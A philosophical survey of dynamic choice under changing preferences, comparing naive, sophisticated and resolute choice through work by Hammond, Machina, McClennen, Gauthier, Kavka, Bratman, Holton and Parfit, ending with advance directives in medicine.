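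Anyone who answers no to both questions has to satisfy the independence axiom. If the choice at 9.05 does not depend on the prize for an orange ball, and the announcement always matches the choice, then the announcement cannot depend on that prize either. But people with the common preferences in the Allais paradox want the certain million if an orange ball pays $1 million and want the gamble if it pays nothing.

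A resolute agent with these preferences says that his choice depends on the other prize. A naive agent says that it does not, but in one of the two versions he doesn't do what he announced. A sophisticated agent announces the choice with the best overall prospect if the announcement will bind him. Otherwise, he announces what he predicts he will do at 9.05.

Hammond (1988) turned this line of thought into a general proof in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*. He defines behaviour as consequentialist if the agent's choices among consequences do not depend on the structure of the tree. He also requires behaviour to be consistent in subtrees, so that the agent treats the rest of a tree as if it were the whole tree. From these requirements, applied to all finite trees, he derives a preference ordering that satisfies the independence axiom. Adding continuity, which means that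 small changes in probability do not cause sudden jumps in behaviour, yields expected utility.

McClennen's lotteries illustrate the proof. In one decision tree, the agent chooses at once between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. In the other, a draw gives him a 34% chance of getting to choose between a certain $2,400 and a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Both trees offer the same two prospects, so a consequentialist must end up with the same one in both. In the tree with the draw, consistency in subtrees requires him to take the certain $2,400 if he gets to choose, because he would take it if that were his whole problem. So he must also pick the 34% chance of $2,400 when he chooses at once. Preferring the 33% chance of $2,500 is therefore irrational on Hammond's account.

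"Consequentialism" means something different here than it does for Machina or for Bradley and Stefánsson. In Hammond's proof, the requirement of consistency in subtrees plays the same role as separability, while the consequentialist requirement rules out the sophisticated agent's different treatment of equivalent trees. McClennen's four conditions break this argument into smaller steps, so critics can say exactly which step they reject.

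Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, argues that a theory of rationality should consider decision trees, rather than just tell people to choose the best plan, because people seldom commit themselves irrevocably to a plan and can usually change their minds. People who follow a theory that departs from expected utility risk revising their plans even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Assessing whole plans only once, at the start, will never reveal this problem.

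Hammond later restated the argument in terms of regret. He borrows an example that the statistician Leonard Savage gave after noticing that his own preferences in the Allais paradox violated the independence axiom. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would raise the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling until he realises that he would never spend $93.85 on a radio if he already had the car. He concludes that he was about to make a mistake.

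Someone could say the same to McClennen's gambler. An extra percentage point of risk seems trivial next to a 66% chance of getting nothing, but he refuses it when he faces it on its own, as a 1 in 34 chance of losing $2,400. On this view, the large background risk distorted his judgement when he made the plan, and he sees the choice clearly at n1.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, calls preferences "prerational" if they can guide behaviour through every finite tree without leading to consequences that the agent could have known he would regret. He proves that prerational preferences must satisfy the independence axiom. Losing a good gamble does not count as regrettable in this sense, because taking it was no mistake. The naive agent in McClennen's tree, however, could have worked out at n0 that his conduct would cost him a dollar in every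 case.

The resolute agent does not lose that dollar, so Hammond must object to him on other grounds. In Hammond's framework, a direct choice between two consequences settles which of them is regrettable. The resolute agent would take the $2,400 in a direct choice at n1, so by this test it is a mistake for him to gamble. But he denies that this is the right test for someone who has reached n1 as part of a larger plan. Hammond's proof assumes that the rest of a tree should be judged on its own, so it cannot persuade someone who rejects that assumption.

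### Machina's reply about risk already borne

Machina accepted that a person who violates expected utility will become inconsistent if he ignores the past, but denied that he has to ignore it. In his view, a risk that the agent ran and escaped is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but that does not make it irrelevant.

His rule is to keep the whole original prospect in view. Let V be the function by which the agent ranks whole prospects at the start. At n1, he has already survived a 66% chance of getting nothing. An agent who obeys separability now compares V($2,400 for certain) with V(the gamble). Machina's agent puts the risk he has survived back into both options. He compares

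V(nothing at 66%, $2,400 at 34%) with V(nothing at 66%, the gamble at 34%).

He compared these same prospects at n0, so he ranks them the same way and gambles. As *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* summarises the idea, the agent derives his later preferences from his earlier ones by taking account of the risk he has borne, so his earlier and later choices always match.

Fairness gives the most persuasive examples of why a past risk might matter. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss the economist Peter Diamond's case of someone who has one indivisible good to give to either Robbie or Bobbie. The giver does not mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a fair coin than simply hand it to either. Bradley and Stefánsson explain this by supposing that a 50% chance of getting the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. If the chance is worth 0.6 as much, for example,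 the toss gives the two of them 1.2 in total, whereas handing over the good gives 1.

Suppose he tosses the coin and Bobbie wins. If he considers only what can still happen, he faces the same choice as before. He can give the good to Bobbie or toss again, and he prefers to toss. He would prefer another toss after that one too, so nobody would ever get the good. Most people would say that Robbie has had his chance and Bobbie should now get the good. They are taking into account a chance that Robbie no longer has, and it is hard to see what is irrational about that.

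Hammond answers such cases by allowing the description of a consequence to include whatever is ethically relevant in its history. "Bobbie gets the good after a fair toss" is then a different consequence from "Bobbie gets the good because someone handed it to him", and the person who stops after one toss is choosing the better consequence. Hammond thinks that many critics of expected utility have overlooked how much it can accommodate in this way, though he exempts Machina and McClennen. But if every difference in how an agent arrived at an outcome makes it a different outcome, then no two trees ever offer the same prospects, and the independence axiom permits any behaviour.

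The money gamble is a harder case for Machina. Robbie's lost chance gives Bobbie a fair claim to the good, but the 66% risk that the gambler escaped seems to give him nothing comparable. If he reaches n1 and forgets how he got there, he still knows that he can have $2,400 or take the gamble, and what each would mean for him. Yet under Machina's rule he cannot decide until someone reminds him of the odds he survived. A defender of separability will find this absurd. Machina's defender can reply that the gambler's preferences were always about whole distributions of outcomes, so he cannot apply them when he has forgotten part of the distribution. The success of that reply depends on whether it makes sense to care about a whole distribution after most of it can no longer happen. It clearly does when fairness is at stake, but the case is much weaker for money.

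### Willpower or a preference that depends on the plan

Lotito treats Machina's agent and McClennen's resolute agent as the same kind because both carry out the plan they ranked first. But two agents can make the same choice at n1 while wanting different things, and McClennen's account fits both agents.

On one reading, resoluteness is willpower. At n1 the agent prefers the $2,400 but gambles because he resolved to. McClennen's informal description supports this reading, since his resolute agent intentionally makes a choice he disprefers. The resolute agent in Hammond's drug example also fits it, because he has the same craving as the naive agent.

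On the other reading, the agent's preference at n1 depends on the plan. He prefers the gamble because he has adopted a plan that includes it, and he would prefer the $2,400 only if he were offered the choice without an earlier plan. The exact definitions support this reading, because D(S(n1)) contains what the agent judges acceptable when he is at n1, and for the resolute agent it contains only the gamble. That judgement conflicts only with the one he would make if he faced the same choice in a new tree.

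*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* reads McClennen as saying that present deliberation produces a rule that governs later choices and shapes the agent's preferences to match. It also finds him asking what could lead a later self to keep a resolution that its own preferences contradict. That question would be pointless if the rule had already reshaped those preferences. Lotito, in *Resolute Choice in interaction*, describes McClennen's answer as a kind of bargain, in which the later self keeps to the plan because it too would be worse off if the agent were not resolute.

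A resolute agent who relies on willpower, and is not sure he has enough, has a reason at n0 to pay for a machine that will make the choice at n1. If his preference instead depends on the plan, he has no more use for the machine than an agent whose preferences never reverse. At n1, an offer to release him from the gamble may tempt the agent who relies on willpower, but the agent whose preference depends on the plan would turn it down without a struggle.

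The two readings also face different objections. Someone who defends willpower has to explain how an agent can rationally act against his own preference. Many economists define preference by what a person chooses, so they could not describe such an agent. Bradley and Stefánsson adopt this convention, under which an agent who deliberately gambles at n1 prefers to gamble. Someone who defends plan-dependent preferences has to explain instead why having made a plan should change what is worth wanting. On this reading the agent also needs little resolve, because he already prefers to follow the plan.

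Machina's agent differs slightly from both, because his preference depends on the risks he has run and not on any plan. Suppose someone enters the lottery by accident, with no plan, and reaches n1. Under Machina's rule, he should gamble, since he has survived the same 66% risk as everyone else there. In his position, an agent whose preference depends on having adopted a plan has no reason to gamble, and neither does one who relies on willpower, because he has not resolved to do anything.

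### When the taste itself changes

McClennen's gambler never changes his ranking of whole plans. At both n0 and n1, he ranks entering the lottery and gambling above entering it and taking the $2,400. He also says at both nodes that he would take the $2,400 in a direct choice. He wavers only because he has two rankings, one of whole plans and one of what lies ahead, and has to decide which should govern his choice at n1.

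Hammond's potential addict has no such stable ranking, since the drug reverses his preference between harmless use and addiction. His decision tree has no chance nodes, so each plan leads to a single outcome. He therefore gets the same answer whether he compares whole plans or only what lies ahead, and that answer reverses after he takes the drug.

Machina's reply therefore doesn't help the addict who wants to stop, because the addict has borne no risk that he could put back into the comparison. If he ranks whole plans at n1 by the preferences he has there, he will carry on, so he can be resolute only by acting on a ranking he no longer holds. In McClennen's terms, a resolute addict gives up separability, as the gambler does, because he stops at n1 although he would carry on if the tree began there. But the gambler can say that he is still doing what he thinks best in the problem as a whole.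 The addict can't say this, so he needs an argument that his earlier ranking has authority over his present one.

Maximizing expected utility does not protect the addict either. The gambler could avoid his reversal by adopting an attitude to risk that satisfies the independence axiom, but the addict faces no risk, so the axiom does not constrain his choice. The same is true of Strotz's consumer, who gives new weights to the remaining dates each year without any uncertainty.

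This difference is easy to miss because McClennen took naive and sophisticated choice from Strotz, who was writing about changing tastes, and applied them, along with his own resolute choice, to gamblers who violate expected utility. His claim that resolute agents do better than naive or sophisticated ones also started from these gamblers. Even if he is right about them, it does not follow that someone whose tastes have changed should keep to his earlier plan.

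In practice it can be hard to tell which kind of reversal has occurred, especially when someone becomes willing to take more risk as he goes along. For example, a climber plans to turn back at two o'clock wherever he is. At two he is just below the summit, the weather is exactly as forecast, and he wants to go on. He could ask what turning-back time he would set if he were at the foot of the mountain again. If he would still say two o'clock, he is in the gambler's position, and he can turn back without overruling his own view of the whole climb. If he would now say three, his attitude to risk has changed, and he needs some other reason to obey the old rule. But his answer may be unreliable, because if he badly wants to reach the summit, he has a motive to decide that two o'clock was always too early.

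## Arguments for keeping the plan, and the objections

### The pragmatic argument

A potential addict who stops at n1 acts on a ranking he no longer holds, so he needs a reason to stop. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier argue on pragmatic grounds that it is rational for people to keep their plans, because those who can keep them do better than those who can't.

The argument for keeping the plan starts from the fact that the resolute addict does better, by the ranking at n0, than the sophisticated or the naive one. He also avoids the burden of binding himself, since he needs no clinic to ration his doses. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, treats sophisticated abstinence as a kind of binding too. Someone who gives up a whole pleasure because she expects to overdo it makes a sacrifice that resolve would have made unnecessary.

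This comparison only counts resolute agents who succeed. Suppose the potential addict values a at 10, c at 6 and b at 0. Taking the drug and resolving to stop is then better on average than abstaining only if his chance of stopping is above 60%. The comparison also relies on the ranking at n0. By the ranking at n1, the naive agent did best of the three.

The next premise is that we should judge a way of deliberating by the results of using it. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) supports it with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better harvesting together than alone. The neighbour will help if he expects help in return. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once he has been helped, returning the help would only take up his time. If at each moment he does what is best for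 him from then on, he won't return it. The neighbour knows this, so each harvests alone.

A farmer who could sincerely promise to return the help would do better. Gauthier concludes that a deliberative procedure is rational if and only if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible. He counts the actions the procedure makes possible, such as giving a sincere promise, as well as the actions it selects.

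An opponent can agree that deliberating this way is beneficial and still call it irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from Derek Parfit in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and since threats no longer work on him, the robber has no reason to stay. Taking the drug was a good idea, but the man's ravings afterwards are still irrational. Perhaps the farmer is likewise irrational to return the help, even if he benefits from deliberating in a way that leads him to do so.

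Gauthier thinks this opponent relies on a false parallel with belief. A belief can be useful and still false, because truth is a standard that does not depend on how anyone reasons. He denies that actions have a similar standard. If an agent's aim is for his life to go well, we should prefer a theory of rationality that does not defeat this aim. Gauthier admits that the opposing view is consistent, so he has given a reason to prefer his own theory but has not proved it.

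The last premise is that an action is rational if a rational procedure selects it. This resembles a claim about moral rules that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", which means following a generally useful rule even when breaking it would plainly be better. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman tries to avoid the charge by defending only a limited version of the two-step argument, which applies to people who carry out a plan from a habit of not reconsidering it. This version does not cover a farmer who has reopened the question and sees that he would gain by leaving for Florida at once.

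The main objection to the pragmatic argument is that a benefit the farmer already has does not seem to give him a reason to act. He gained from being ready to return the help, but his crops are now in the barn whether or not he returns it.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case where the benefit comes entirely before the act. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you intend to drink it, and if you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You are then free to change your mind.

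Kavka also rules out binding, so you can form the intention only by making up your mind. You may not arrange to be killed, or to lose your fortune to a party you dislike, if you fail to drink. Nor may you have a hypnotist implant the intention.

Most people would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But you know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon, drinking will bring you only the illness. If you plan to change your mind after midnight, you do not intend to drink. Kavka argues that people base their intentions on reasons to act. The money gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, and you can't form an intention at will any more than you can form a belief at will. According to *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers who discuss the case agree that an ordinary rational person could not form the intention just by deciding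 to.

Gauthier thinks a rational person could form the intention to drink the toxin, because she would go on to drink it. She will be better off with the million and a day's illness than with neither, and she can have the million only if she is the sort of person who drinks. He also imagines the billionaire allowing you to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth that releases the toxin in the morning. Most people would think an unpleasant night worth a million dollars. Gauthier argues that simply deciding to drink must then be better still, since it gets you the same million without the night on the couch.

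His opponents accept that making up your mind would be the best method if it worked, but deny that this makes it rational to drink. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy argues that an intention can be rational without making the act rational, whether one appeals to self-interest or to a promise made to oneself. Mele (1996) also criticises Gauthier's and McClennen's solutions, in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*. Many readers find drinking the toxin absurd and object to any theory of resolute choice that requires it.

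The toxin puzzle is a strong objection to the general claim that good results justify keeping a plan. It is a weaker objection to keeping ordinary plans, because most of them bring benefits only if people carry them out. The retirement saver gets no pension just by intending to save. The potential addict falls between her and the toxin drinker. At n1 he has already had the pleasure of trying the drug, but stopping would still protect his health, even if he no longer thinks that worth the sacrifice.

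### Gauthier's condition

Gauthier argues that when the time comes to act, an agent should keep his commitment if his life will then go at least as well as it would have gone had he never made one. Otherwise, the commitment was foolish, and he should do whatever is best now.

On one view, as MacIntosh (2022) restates it, it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never formed it, so it is never rational to form such an intention either. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for an object that the seller would have sold for $50. On this view, if the object is worth $100 to the buyer, he should pay, because he is no worse off than he would have been without a deal. But if he has promised to meet a friend tomorrow, whatever happens, and then remembers that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, he should break the promise.

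In Hammond's example, the potential addict prefers b to a at n1, but the example leaves open where he then ranks c. Suppose that without a plan he would have made a sophisticated choice and abstained. If his ranking at n1 is b, a, c, he is glad to have tried the drug even if he must now stop. Keeping the plan is better for him than never having adopted it, so he should stop. If his ranking is b, c, a, he would rather never have started than start and have to stop. Keeping the plan is then worse for him than never having adopted it, so he may carry on. Since he can foresee this at n0, he cannot sincerely resolve to stop, and he should abstain.

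The result also depends on what he would have done without the plan. Gauthier asks the agent to imagine the best he could have done without a commitment. If the addict imagines that he would have taken the drug and carried on, he has to compare a with b, and by n1 he prefers b. The condition then fails on either ranking. It supports his plan only if he would otherwise have abstained. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier sets changes of values aside, so applying the condition to the addict goes beyond the cases he meant to cover.

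McClennen's gambler raises a similar problem. Without his plan he would have taken the added option, which pays $2,401 with a 34% chance and $1 otherwise. If the draw that brought him to n1 would also have decided that option, he knows at n1 that he would now have $2,401 for certain. He prefers that to the gamble, so by Gauthier's condition he should abandon his plan. If a separate draw would have decided it, he would have had only a 34% chance of the $2,401, so he should keep his plan and gamble.

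Gauthier discusses plans that are good bets but turn out badly. In another version of the harvest story, the farmer scores 5 if he harvests alone. If the neighbours help each other, he scores 8 with a probability of 0.8 and 0 with a probability of 0.2, an average of 6.4, so it is worth promising to help in return. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him with 0 rather than 5, so under the condition he need not keep it. The neighbour scores 9 alone, 10 if he gets help in return and 0 if he doesn't. If the farmer will return the help only when he is lucky, the neighbour can expect an average of 8 from helping, which is less than he scores alone, so he refuses.

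Gauthier's solution is to assess policies as well as single commitments. If the farmer has a policy of making and keeping such promises, and the policy as a whole has left him better off than having none, he should also keep the ones that turn out badly. A firm with a policy of retaliating against price cuts can have the same kind of reason to retaliate when it would be cheaper not to. But no policy can justify a commitment that, if it went wrong, would lose the agent more than the whole policy gains him. Gauthier's example is a threat that would be disastrous for the person who made it if he had to carry it out.

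Gauthier once held that an agent should carry out any commitment that was rational when he made it. Parfit (2001) describes an agent who trains himself to ignore threats because this is the only way to protect his freedom from a person who regularly makes them. One day that person threatens to blow them both up unless the agent hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's view, it would be rational for the agent to ignore the threat, even knowing that they will both die. Gauthier later gave up this view.

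### When the standard itself changes

Gauthier's farmer wants the same things before and after the harvest. Thoma discusses someone whose preferences change during a coffee break. This person plans to watch one episode of a television series and then go back to work, but after the first episode wants to watch another.

| Time | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first episode | One episode | None | Two |
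| After the first episode | Two | One episode | None |
| After a second episode | One episode | None | Two |

If she is sophisticated, she predicts that she would watch two episodes if she started, so she watches none. Yet at all three times she prefers one episode to none. A resolution to stop after one episode meets Gauthier's condition, provided she would otherwise have watched none. After the first episode she still prefers one to none, so she should stop.

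Thoma argues that this does not show that stopping is rational. On Gauthier's theory, the condition has authority because it is part of the way of deliberating that serves the agent best. But the agent's preferences change after the first episode, and a way of deliberating that let her watch a second episode would then serve her better. In the pragmatic argument, success is measured by the agent's current preferences, so the argument gives her no reason to stop when she is deciding whether to watch another episode.

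In a later paper, Gauthier pointed out that even someone who is giving in to temptation usually hopes to resist it tomorrow. The viewer would rather always stop after one episode than never do so. Thoma replies that the viewer would like it even better to make an exception today and stop after one episode from tomorrow. The viewer has a reason to reject this strategy only if she wants to treat similar occasions alike. Thoma gives that kind of desire a central place in her thesis, *Advice for the Steady* (2017). She argues that the main requirements of decision theory apply only to people who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and in different settings.

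McClennen has a different argument for stopping. All the viewer's successive selves prefer one episode to none, so each gains if they cooperate, as the two farmers do. Thoma thinks the comparison fails whether we treat the selves as separate agents or as one person. If they are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything. She is like a farmer who takes a break halfway through his harvest and comes back to find that his neighbour has finished it. He may feel grateful, but he has no self-interested reason to return the favour. If the selves are one person, she has changed her mind. She is then like a farmer who no longer wants help with his harvest, and nobody should insist on helping him.

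Thoma suggests that a person's preferences can misrepresent what she really wants. Perhaps the viewer wanted to finish her work all along and lost sight of this after the first episode. Then she should stop watching because that serves her desires, and she needs no special argument for resolve. If her desires have really changed, the arguments for resolve fail. Thoma allows one exception, for cases where a person's desires don't settle which of two rankings she should have. Sticking to one ranking can then save her from a result that is worse on both, such as a coffee break with no television.

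Verbeek also relies on the possibility of misjudgement, but to defend planning. In his example, Ulysses will pass a bar on his way home. He suspects that he will not weigh his reasons properly once his friends call out to him, so he decides beforehand what to do. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who thinks girls are disgusting and can see from older boys that he will change his mind. Mark has no reason to distrust his later judgement, so he should not make plans to resist it. On this account, having made a plan first is not enough reason to follow it over a later judgement.

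### Regret and reconsideration

Bratman (1998), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, starts from the purpose of plans. People settle on partial plans in advance and fill in the details later, which helps them organise their lives and coordinate with others. Planning would be little use if they reopened each plan whenever their preferences wavered. But this general need for stability does not determine which plans someone should keep when she would now rather drop them.

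In the lecture notes *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) uses two principles to explain Bratman's problem. The first is that you should not form an intention if you believe you should rationally revise it when the time comes. The second is that what you should do at that time depends on how you rank your options then. Anyone who accepts both must choose in the sophisticated way. Someone who drops the second can act on the earlier ranking, but Holton objects that this makes an agent too much like a machine locked into its plan.

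Bratman's solution is to look at how the agent will feel when the plan is over. His no-regret condition has two parts:

- If you stick to the plan, you will be glad of it at the end.
- If you abandon it, you will regret this at the end.

The television viewer meets both parts, since by the end of her break she will again think that one episode was best. Someone who drinks the toxin meets neither, because he will not be glad that he made himself ill for money he already had, and he will have nothing to regret if he doesn't drink. Bratman can therefore defend ordinary resistance to temptation without saying that anyone should drink the toxin.

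Whether the condition supports the potential addict's plan depends on how long the drug's effect on his preferences lasts. If he will look back on the damage to his health and wish that he had stopped, the condition supports his plan. If the drug changes his preferences for good, he may never regret becoming an addict, and the condition gives him no reason to stop.

Holton tests the condition on a man called Yuri, who is in love with both Tonia and Lara. Yuri vows lifelong commitment to whichever he is with, and gradually loses the trust of both. It would clearly be rational for him to choose one of them and stay with her. But if he is contented by nature, he will not regret his choice whether he stays or leaves, and if he is discontented, he will regret it either way. He therefore meets only one part of the condition in each case, so avoiding regret cannot be the only reason to keep a plan.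 Bratman does not treat the condition as an absolute rule either, since he accepts that regret is sometimes misguided.

Bratman's explanation of why regret matters has changed. According to Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, he first stressed the practical need for stable intentions and later based the regret condition on a theory of which attitudes have the authority to speak for the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a further change in his work from 2014 and 2018. When rationality requires someone to keep a plan that conflicts with her current preferences, Bratman now suggests that it may put pressure on her to change those preferences, rather than require her to act against them. On this later view, a resolute person doesn't need willpower if her preferences respond as they should, though someone with a craving may find it just as hard to change her preferences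 as to act against them.

Holton's own account of resolve, in his 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, concerns an earlier step, which is whether the person reconsiders at all. He describes a resolution as an intention formed to withstand desires that a person expects to have later. She shows strength of will by not reconsidering it when they arrive. The viewer who follows this advice turns the television off without weighing a second episode against her work, so she never reaches a judgement that she would have to defy. It can be rational for her to have this habit even though she would change her mind if she reconsidered.

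In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman (2017) asks why the view an agent would reach by deliberating again should not decide what is rational for her now, and he criticises both Holton and Bratman on this point. His own answer is that someone who forms an intention expects the story she is living out to carry her later self along. Holton's approach also requires control over one's attention. A viewer may manage not to think about the second episode, but an addict with a strong craving may be unable to think about anything else. Once the addict has reopened the question, a habit of not reconsidering can't help him answer it.

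Today's choice may also affect later ones. In his lecture notes, Holton discusses the thought that "if I hold out now, I will hold out in the future", which he takes from the psychiatrist George Ainslie. If this is true, the agent still gains something by resisting temptation, and the objection that the benefits of planning are already fixed is somewhat weaker. Holton asks whether the thought is accurate, since someone who resists in order to prove that he can may be distorting the evidence. But he notes that this may not matter here, because a person who refrains from smoking to see himself as able to refrain is still not smoking.

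### Stopping in time without a plan

The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resisting temptation requires a plan. In their example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone takes a break from writing an important memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing will never prevent him from finishing, but if he goes on long enough he will run out of time. So he has to stop at some point, although no particular point is the right one.

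Bratman would advise him to choose a time and stick to it. Tenenbaum and Raffman say that he only needs to stop soon enough. At each moment he is permitted to work on the memo even if doing something else would be better at that moment, and rationality requires him to do so often enough to finish it. If he had planned to stop at three o'clock but carried on until five past and still finished the memo comfortably, he did nothing irrational.

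Tenenbaum and Raffman give the same diagnosis of Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers to go up. At the highest settings he would be in agony and would give up all the money to return to 0. His preferences do not change over time, and his problem is not obviously a lack of resolve. In their view, his goal of avoiding extreme pain is too vague to forbid any single step, but he still has to stop before the pain becomes extreme.

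Their account suits temptations that build up gradually. It would suit the potential addict if he could safely take many separate doses before the harm became serious. In Hammond's tree, however, a single choice at n1 determines whether he ends up with harmless use or addiction, and McClennen's gambler also chooses only once. Neither has a later chance to make up for giving in. Even in gradual cases, the freedom to choose when to stop makes it easy to put off stopping.

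### Between sophisticated and resolute choice

Some proposals limit resolute choice to the cases where it is most valuable. In the 1990s the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed "wise choice", which combines elements of sophisticated and resolute choice. McClennen's lottery provides a test of a simple rule that is similar, though not Rabinowicz's own formulation. Suppose that instead of the added option, the agent can pay a dollar at the start for a machine that will make him gamble at n1.

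He first predicts what he would do at n1 without the machine, and finds that he would take the certain $2,400. He next works out the sophisticated plan, which is to pay for the machine. Finally, he checks whether any plan he has discarded would leave him better off however the lottery turns out. Gambling at n1 without the machine would always leave him a dollar better off, so he enters the lottery without it and gambles. If no discarded plan had been better in every case, he would have kept to the sophisticated one.

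An agent who follows this rule relies on resolve less often than a fully resolute agent, but exercising it is just as hard. At n1 he still has to turn down $2,400 that he would rather take. He also has to know in advance that he will turn it down. Otherwise, his prediction at the start was right and he should have paid for the machine.

Jean-Yves Jaffray's procedure in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* relies on cooperation between an agent's successive selves. Jaffray thinks they have some reason to cooperate, because they share many interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. Their common goal is to avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does at least as well in every case and better in at least one.

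His example uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. In a version with small sums, the agent can settle before a coin toss for a sure $1, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow. Or he can wait for the toss and then choose a bet. After heads, he can have either $100 if the ball is red, or a sure $2 plus $100 if it is black. After tails, he has the same choice with yellow in place of black.

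Before the toss, a plan to bet on black after heads and yellow after tails has exactly a one-third chance of winning, however many of the 60 balls are black. After the toss, following the plan means betting on a colour whose share the agent does not know, and like most people he would rather bet on red. A sophisticated agent foresees this. Waiting would give him a one-third chance of $100, so he immediately takes the same chance plus an extra dollar. But if he had waited and followed the plan, he would have been another dollar better off in every case.

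The least demanding version of Jaffray's proposal is "justifiable choice". Each self's only commitment is to choose moves that belong to at least one undominated strategy. To find these moves, the agent assigns probabilities to the colours, works out the best strategy by backward induction, and repeats this with other probabilities. He keeps the moves that appear in at least one of the resulting strategies, then makes a sophisticated choice among them. In the example he can no longer settle at once, so he waits and bets on red. This strategy is undominated, but his first self likes it slightly less than settling. In larger trees, the selves may also combine moves from different undominated strategies into a dominated one.

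Jaffray's fuller procedure prevents this by having the agent compare complete continuations, each taken from a single undominated strategy. He still works backwards, and at each node he picks the continuation he likes best from there. Later selves have to carry out the continuation an earlier self picks. At the start, the agent adopts the strategy of betting on black after heads and yellow after tails, because he prefers it to betting on red both times.

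His later self may find this hard to accept. If he treats the unknown chance of black as one in five, then after heads the bet on red seems worth about $33 and the bet on black only $22, so by his own estimate cooperation costs him about $11. Jaffray doubts that selves would make unlimited sacrifices, and in the final version of the procedure he sets a maximum. If each self will give up as much as $12, the agent can keep the strategy. If the limit is $10, the self who sees heads refuses, and the agent falls back on red. In some trees at least one self will reject every candidate, and the procedure then fails.

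An agent who uses this version has to estimate at the start how much each later self will give up. This is easier for the person with the urn than for the potential addict. The selves who bet on the urn disagree about risks, but they value money the same way, so they can agree on what counts as a small sacrifice. The addict's selves disagree about whether addiction is worse than stopping, and a sacrifice that seems small at n0 may seem unbearable at n1.

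## Whether the earlier or the later preference should count

If an agent's earlier and later selves disagree about which losses are serious, they cannot settle their dispute by limiting what each gives up. A resolute agent settles it in favour of the earlier self. But coming first doesn't in itself entitle the earlier self to prevail, and the later self has to live with the result.

### Temptation and the Russian heir

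In ordinary temptation, such as the television viewer's wish for a second episode, the earlier preference has a good claim to count, because the later one soon passes and she will regret giving in.

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) describes a different kind of change. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will automatically give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks as only his later self. By middle age his ideals have faded, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

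Parfit compares the heir with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can refuse him because addiction clouds his judgement. Ulysses's judgement is also clouded when he is tied to the mast, but the older heir's is not. Most people think that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him. If the heir's wife agrees, she can think she is still bound only if she believes that the man asking is not, in the relevant sense, the man she made her promise to.

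The wife can think this if she accepts Parfit's view of personal identity. On this view, a person's survival consists in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which vary in strength. Parfit compares people with nations. Historians divide England's past into Anglo-Saxon and medieval England without supposing that one became the other at a precise moment. The wife can likewise divide her husband's life between two successive selves. She made her promise to the young man, who is no longer there to release her.

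Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this argument also undermines the young man's position. Parfit holds that a person can bind only his present self by a promise. If so, the young man has no right to sign away land that a later self will inherit. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed after twenty years, so the promise may no longer bind her. And the husband, though no longer a socialist, still has some of his memories, projects and traits, so he may keep some of his right to release her.

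Suppose Parfit's case is reversed, so that the young heir believes firmly in keeping the estates, fears that he will become a socialist, and makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away. Many people who side with the young man in Parfit's version would side with the older one here. If so, they are judging what should happen to the land, and the order of the preferences matters little to them. In the 1984 version of the story, which Beck quotes, the young man calls his later self "corrupted", which implies that the earlier preference is better.

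### Advance directives in medicine

Doctors face a similar conflict when a patient has written an advance directive, a document stating which treatments she would want or refuse if she became unable to decide. People disagree about whether a choice made in one state of health should bind the same person in a very different and usually worse one. In psychiatry, some patients make "Ulysses contracts", which tell doctors to follow the wishes these patients expressed while competent over any they express when they are not. These contracts can be used, for example, by people with schizophrenia who stop taking their medication because they seem to have recovered.

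The psychiatric patient is in much the same position as the smoker. Her illness impairs her judgement, and if treatment restores it, she can say whether she is glad the doctors kept to her instructions. Her answer shows whether her plan met Bratman's no-regret condition.

Dementia is a harder case. Suppose a professor who prizes her intellect signs an advance directive refusing life-prolonging treatment once she no longer recognises her family. Years later she has reached that point, but she enjoys music and her garden. She catches pneumonia and asks for something to make her better. She will never again be able to give a considered verdict on the directive. She may not be competent to revoke it, but her present enjoyment could still count.

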